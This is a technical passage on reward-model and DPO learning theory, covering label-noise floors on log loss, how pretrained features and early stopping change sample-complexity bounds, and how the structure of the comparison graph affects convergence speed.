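If the better response in every pair wins 73% of the time, even the true reward predicts only 73% of labels correctly, and its log loss is 0.582. A reward model close to this level cannot improve much, whatever its convergence rate. In the experiment on summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single human. When Aouad and colleagues added Bradley-Terry noise, 33.6% of the labels changed, so the model that defined the true reward would have matched only 66.4% of the noisy labels.

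This floor can distort a fitted exponent. With $d=4{,}096$, the excess log loss $d/(2n)$ falls from 0.0205 to 0.0020 as $n$ increases from 100,000 to a million, so its exponent is $-1$. The total log loss falls only from 0.603 to 0.584, and a power law fitted to these totals has an exponent of about $-0.013$. Anyone comparing a measured curve with a bound therefore has to estimate the floor and subtract it first. A stronger evaluator without sampling noise, such as the large reward model used by Aouad and colleagues, avoids part of this problem.

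### Pretrained features reduce the need for comparisons

In the theory of linear rewards, $d$ counts all features equally. But a pretrained model may already represent helpfulness or correctness in a few directions, in which case the comparisons are needed only to estimate the weights on those directions. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of better features by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter reward models with and without their forum training. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the forum training raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the fine-tuning set had about 7,000 comparisons, by 3.0 points at 100,000, and by 0.9 points at 800,000. The datasets also differed in content, but the results suggest that better features can replace some of the labelled data.

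Those features do not have to come from human judgements. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* trained reward models to match beginnings and endings of web documents, using 11 million tokens and no annotations. Average accuracy on RewardBench v2 rose by up to 7.7 points. A learning curve based only on labelled comparisons would not show this improvement.

### Early stopping changes what the bound should measure

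Most bounds for reward models and DPO describe the exact minimum of the training loss, but developers often make only one or a few passes over the data. Near a tie, the log loss curves by $\lambda/4$ along a feature direction, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. After $T$ steps of size $h$, gradient descent has removed a fraction of about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{h\lambda}{4}\right)^T$$

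of the initial error in that direction. If $hT/4=1{,}000$ and the eigenvalues are $1,\frac14,\frac19,\dots$, only about 31 of 4,096 directions are close to converged. The random error is then roughly what a model with 31 features would have, and $\sqrt{d/n}$ drops from 0.20 to 0.018. Early stopping therefore makes the worst-case bound too pessimistic about random error, but it adds a bias if the true reward depends on the other directions. Collecting more comparisons without training for longer does not remove that bias.

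Nika and colleagues' convergence proof for gradient descent on the DPO loss uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the excess training loss. Under this condition, training cannot stall at a poor point, and the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. However, their bound on how fast the gradient can change grows exponentially with $\beta$ times the cap on the weights, and a larger bound requires smaller steps, which slow convergence.

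*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* proves linear convergence for DPO on finite samples when a linear reward generates the preferences. The speed depends on how evenly the prompts' representations vary and on the graph of comparisons, in which each response is a point and each compared pair is an edge. The relevant properties of the graph are its maximum degree, which is the largest number of edges meeting at any point, and its algebraic connectivity, which is low when removing a few edges would split the graph.

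The number of gradient descent steps on such a graph typically grows with the maximum degree divided by the algebraic connectivity. This ratio is about 20 if annotators compare ten responses in a chain and 0.9 if they compare every pair, so the chain would need over 20 times as many steps to reach the same training accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that a chain also increases the statistical error, so a poor choice of pairs can require both more comparisons and longer training.
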